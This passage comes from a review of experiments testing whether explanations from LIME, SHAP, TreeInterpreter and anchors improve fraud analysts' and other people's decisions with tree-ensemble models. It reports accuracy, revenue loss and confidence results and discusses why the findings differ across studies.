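The studies closest to real use of a tree ensemble come from fraud detection. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with three professional analysts and a variant of a random forest that an online retailer was already using. The analysts decided whether to accept payments with middling risk scores. They saw the payment data alone, then the data with the forest's score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanation listed six features and came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which uses Saabas's path-based method.

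Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Fifteen percent of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real data, compared with half in the 2021 experiment. Analysts could also pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. The researchers added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing random features and one listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp. They also estimated the share of possible revenue the retailer would lose to wrong decisions, because rejecting a good customer and accepting a large fraud cost different amounts.

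| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
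| With random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In 2021 the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Adding explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. In 2022 the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, and explanations brought no measurable benefit. The three real methods together slowed the analysts down, and the sham explanations led to about the same losses as the real ones.

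Accuracy is a poor measure of performance in the second experiment. Someone who accepted every payment would be right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts in any group, but would catch no fraud. The LIME group had the highest accuracy of the seven groups but also the highest estimated loss, although its loss was not significantly different from that of the other groups.

LIME's explanations also varied least from case to case. In 2021 they used 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in almost 90 percent of the explanations. SHAP used 89 features and TreeInterpreter 107. LIME's wide default kernel may partly explain this repetition. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), which used the same setting, suggests that a feature that recurs across explanations does little to help an analyst tell fraud from legitimate payments.

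### More confidence without better decisions

Explanations did not improve the analysts' decisions in 2022, but they made the analysts more confident. Analysts said they were sure of 24 percent of their decisions when they saw the score alone and 36 percent when they also saw LIME. They also rated the available information more highly with LIME. The analysts could tell real explanations from sham ones, and the sham ones did not raise their confidence. Because the sham explanations came last, growing familiarity with the task cannot be the whole reason for the increase.

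In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. They tested eight versions of Shapley values on a logistic regression and on boosted trees trained with LightGBM. No version clearly made people more accurate than the model's score alone did, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which explanations people found clear or which made them confident. Sérgio Jesus and other employees of Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, took part in all three studies, so a replication by an unconnected group would be useful.

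Confidence in a model does harm when the model is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but explaining it didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based explanations can have this effect too. This matters for anchors because a short rule shown with a precision of 97 percent looks authoritative.

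Explanations do not always raise trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six displays, including LIME, SHAP and anchors, on biased models and found that better comprehension was associated with lower trust. The students in the wolf and husky experiment also lost trust once they understood the classifier, and in both cases lower trust was a good outcome.

### Why the results differ

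The task seems to matter most. LIME worked well when people had to judge the model itself and the explanation contained the evidence they needed, such as a patch of snow. An analyst judging a payment has to know whether the customer is honest, and a list of the forest's main features may add little to the payment data. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which success at predicting a model's output did not carry over to a real decision task. Hase and Bansal's positive result for LIME is therefore weak evidence that LIME would help a loan officer make better loans.

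Bansal and colleagues offer another reason for some of the positive findings. In the earlier studies they reviewed, explanations improved decisions only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best human-AI team. People can then make better decisions just by agreeing with the AI more often, so an explanation can help by persuading them, even if they learn nothing from it.

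Differences in expertise explain less of the variation in results. Beginners might have more to learn from an explanation than the fraud analysts, who were experts and may already have known the signals that the forest used. But *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts judged cases from the adult data with advice from a random forest. They did worse with advice and feature weights than with no advice, and did better only when the advice came with similar past cases. Expertise may not help people read LIME's charts either. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), LIME users with little expertise scored higher than experienced ones, and their confidence was unrelated to their scores.

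The format of an explanation matters in some tasks, such as those with the mushrooms and wines, but no format is best for every task. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that explanations improved performance, understanding and trust regardless of format. Its participants worked with a program that searches for good settings, which is very different from reviewing a classifier's decisions.

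These negative results are not conclusive. Jesus and colleagues planned their sample to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a smaller but valuable gain. Amarasinghe and colleagues had 500 payments per group and could still have missed a gain of three points. Hase and Bansal did not let students look back at the explained examples while making predictions, and some students found the examples hard to remember. Hase and Bansal also did not use submodular pick, which had helped the crowd workers, and they acknowledge that LIME and anchors might have done better with it.

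The format of the explanations in the fraud studies may also have been too crude. The analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that explanations did help them see where to look, but they wanted more context, such as how the listed features related to past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so they wouldn't have to scan the entire payment. The experiment did not test whether these changes would help.

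The evidence favours using LIME to check models rather than to make individual decisions. A further defence of LIME is that it is meant only for checking, but the 2016 paper also presents it as an aid to decisions, using the example of an explanation that helps a doctor decide about a flu patient. A bank that wants to use LIME or anchors for individual decisions should test them on its own loan officers, comparing those who see real explanations with one group that sees only the forest's score and another that sees a sham explanation. It should also measure the quality of the loans, because officers who feel surer of their decisions may still be making the same mistakes.
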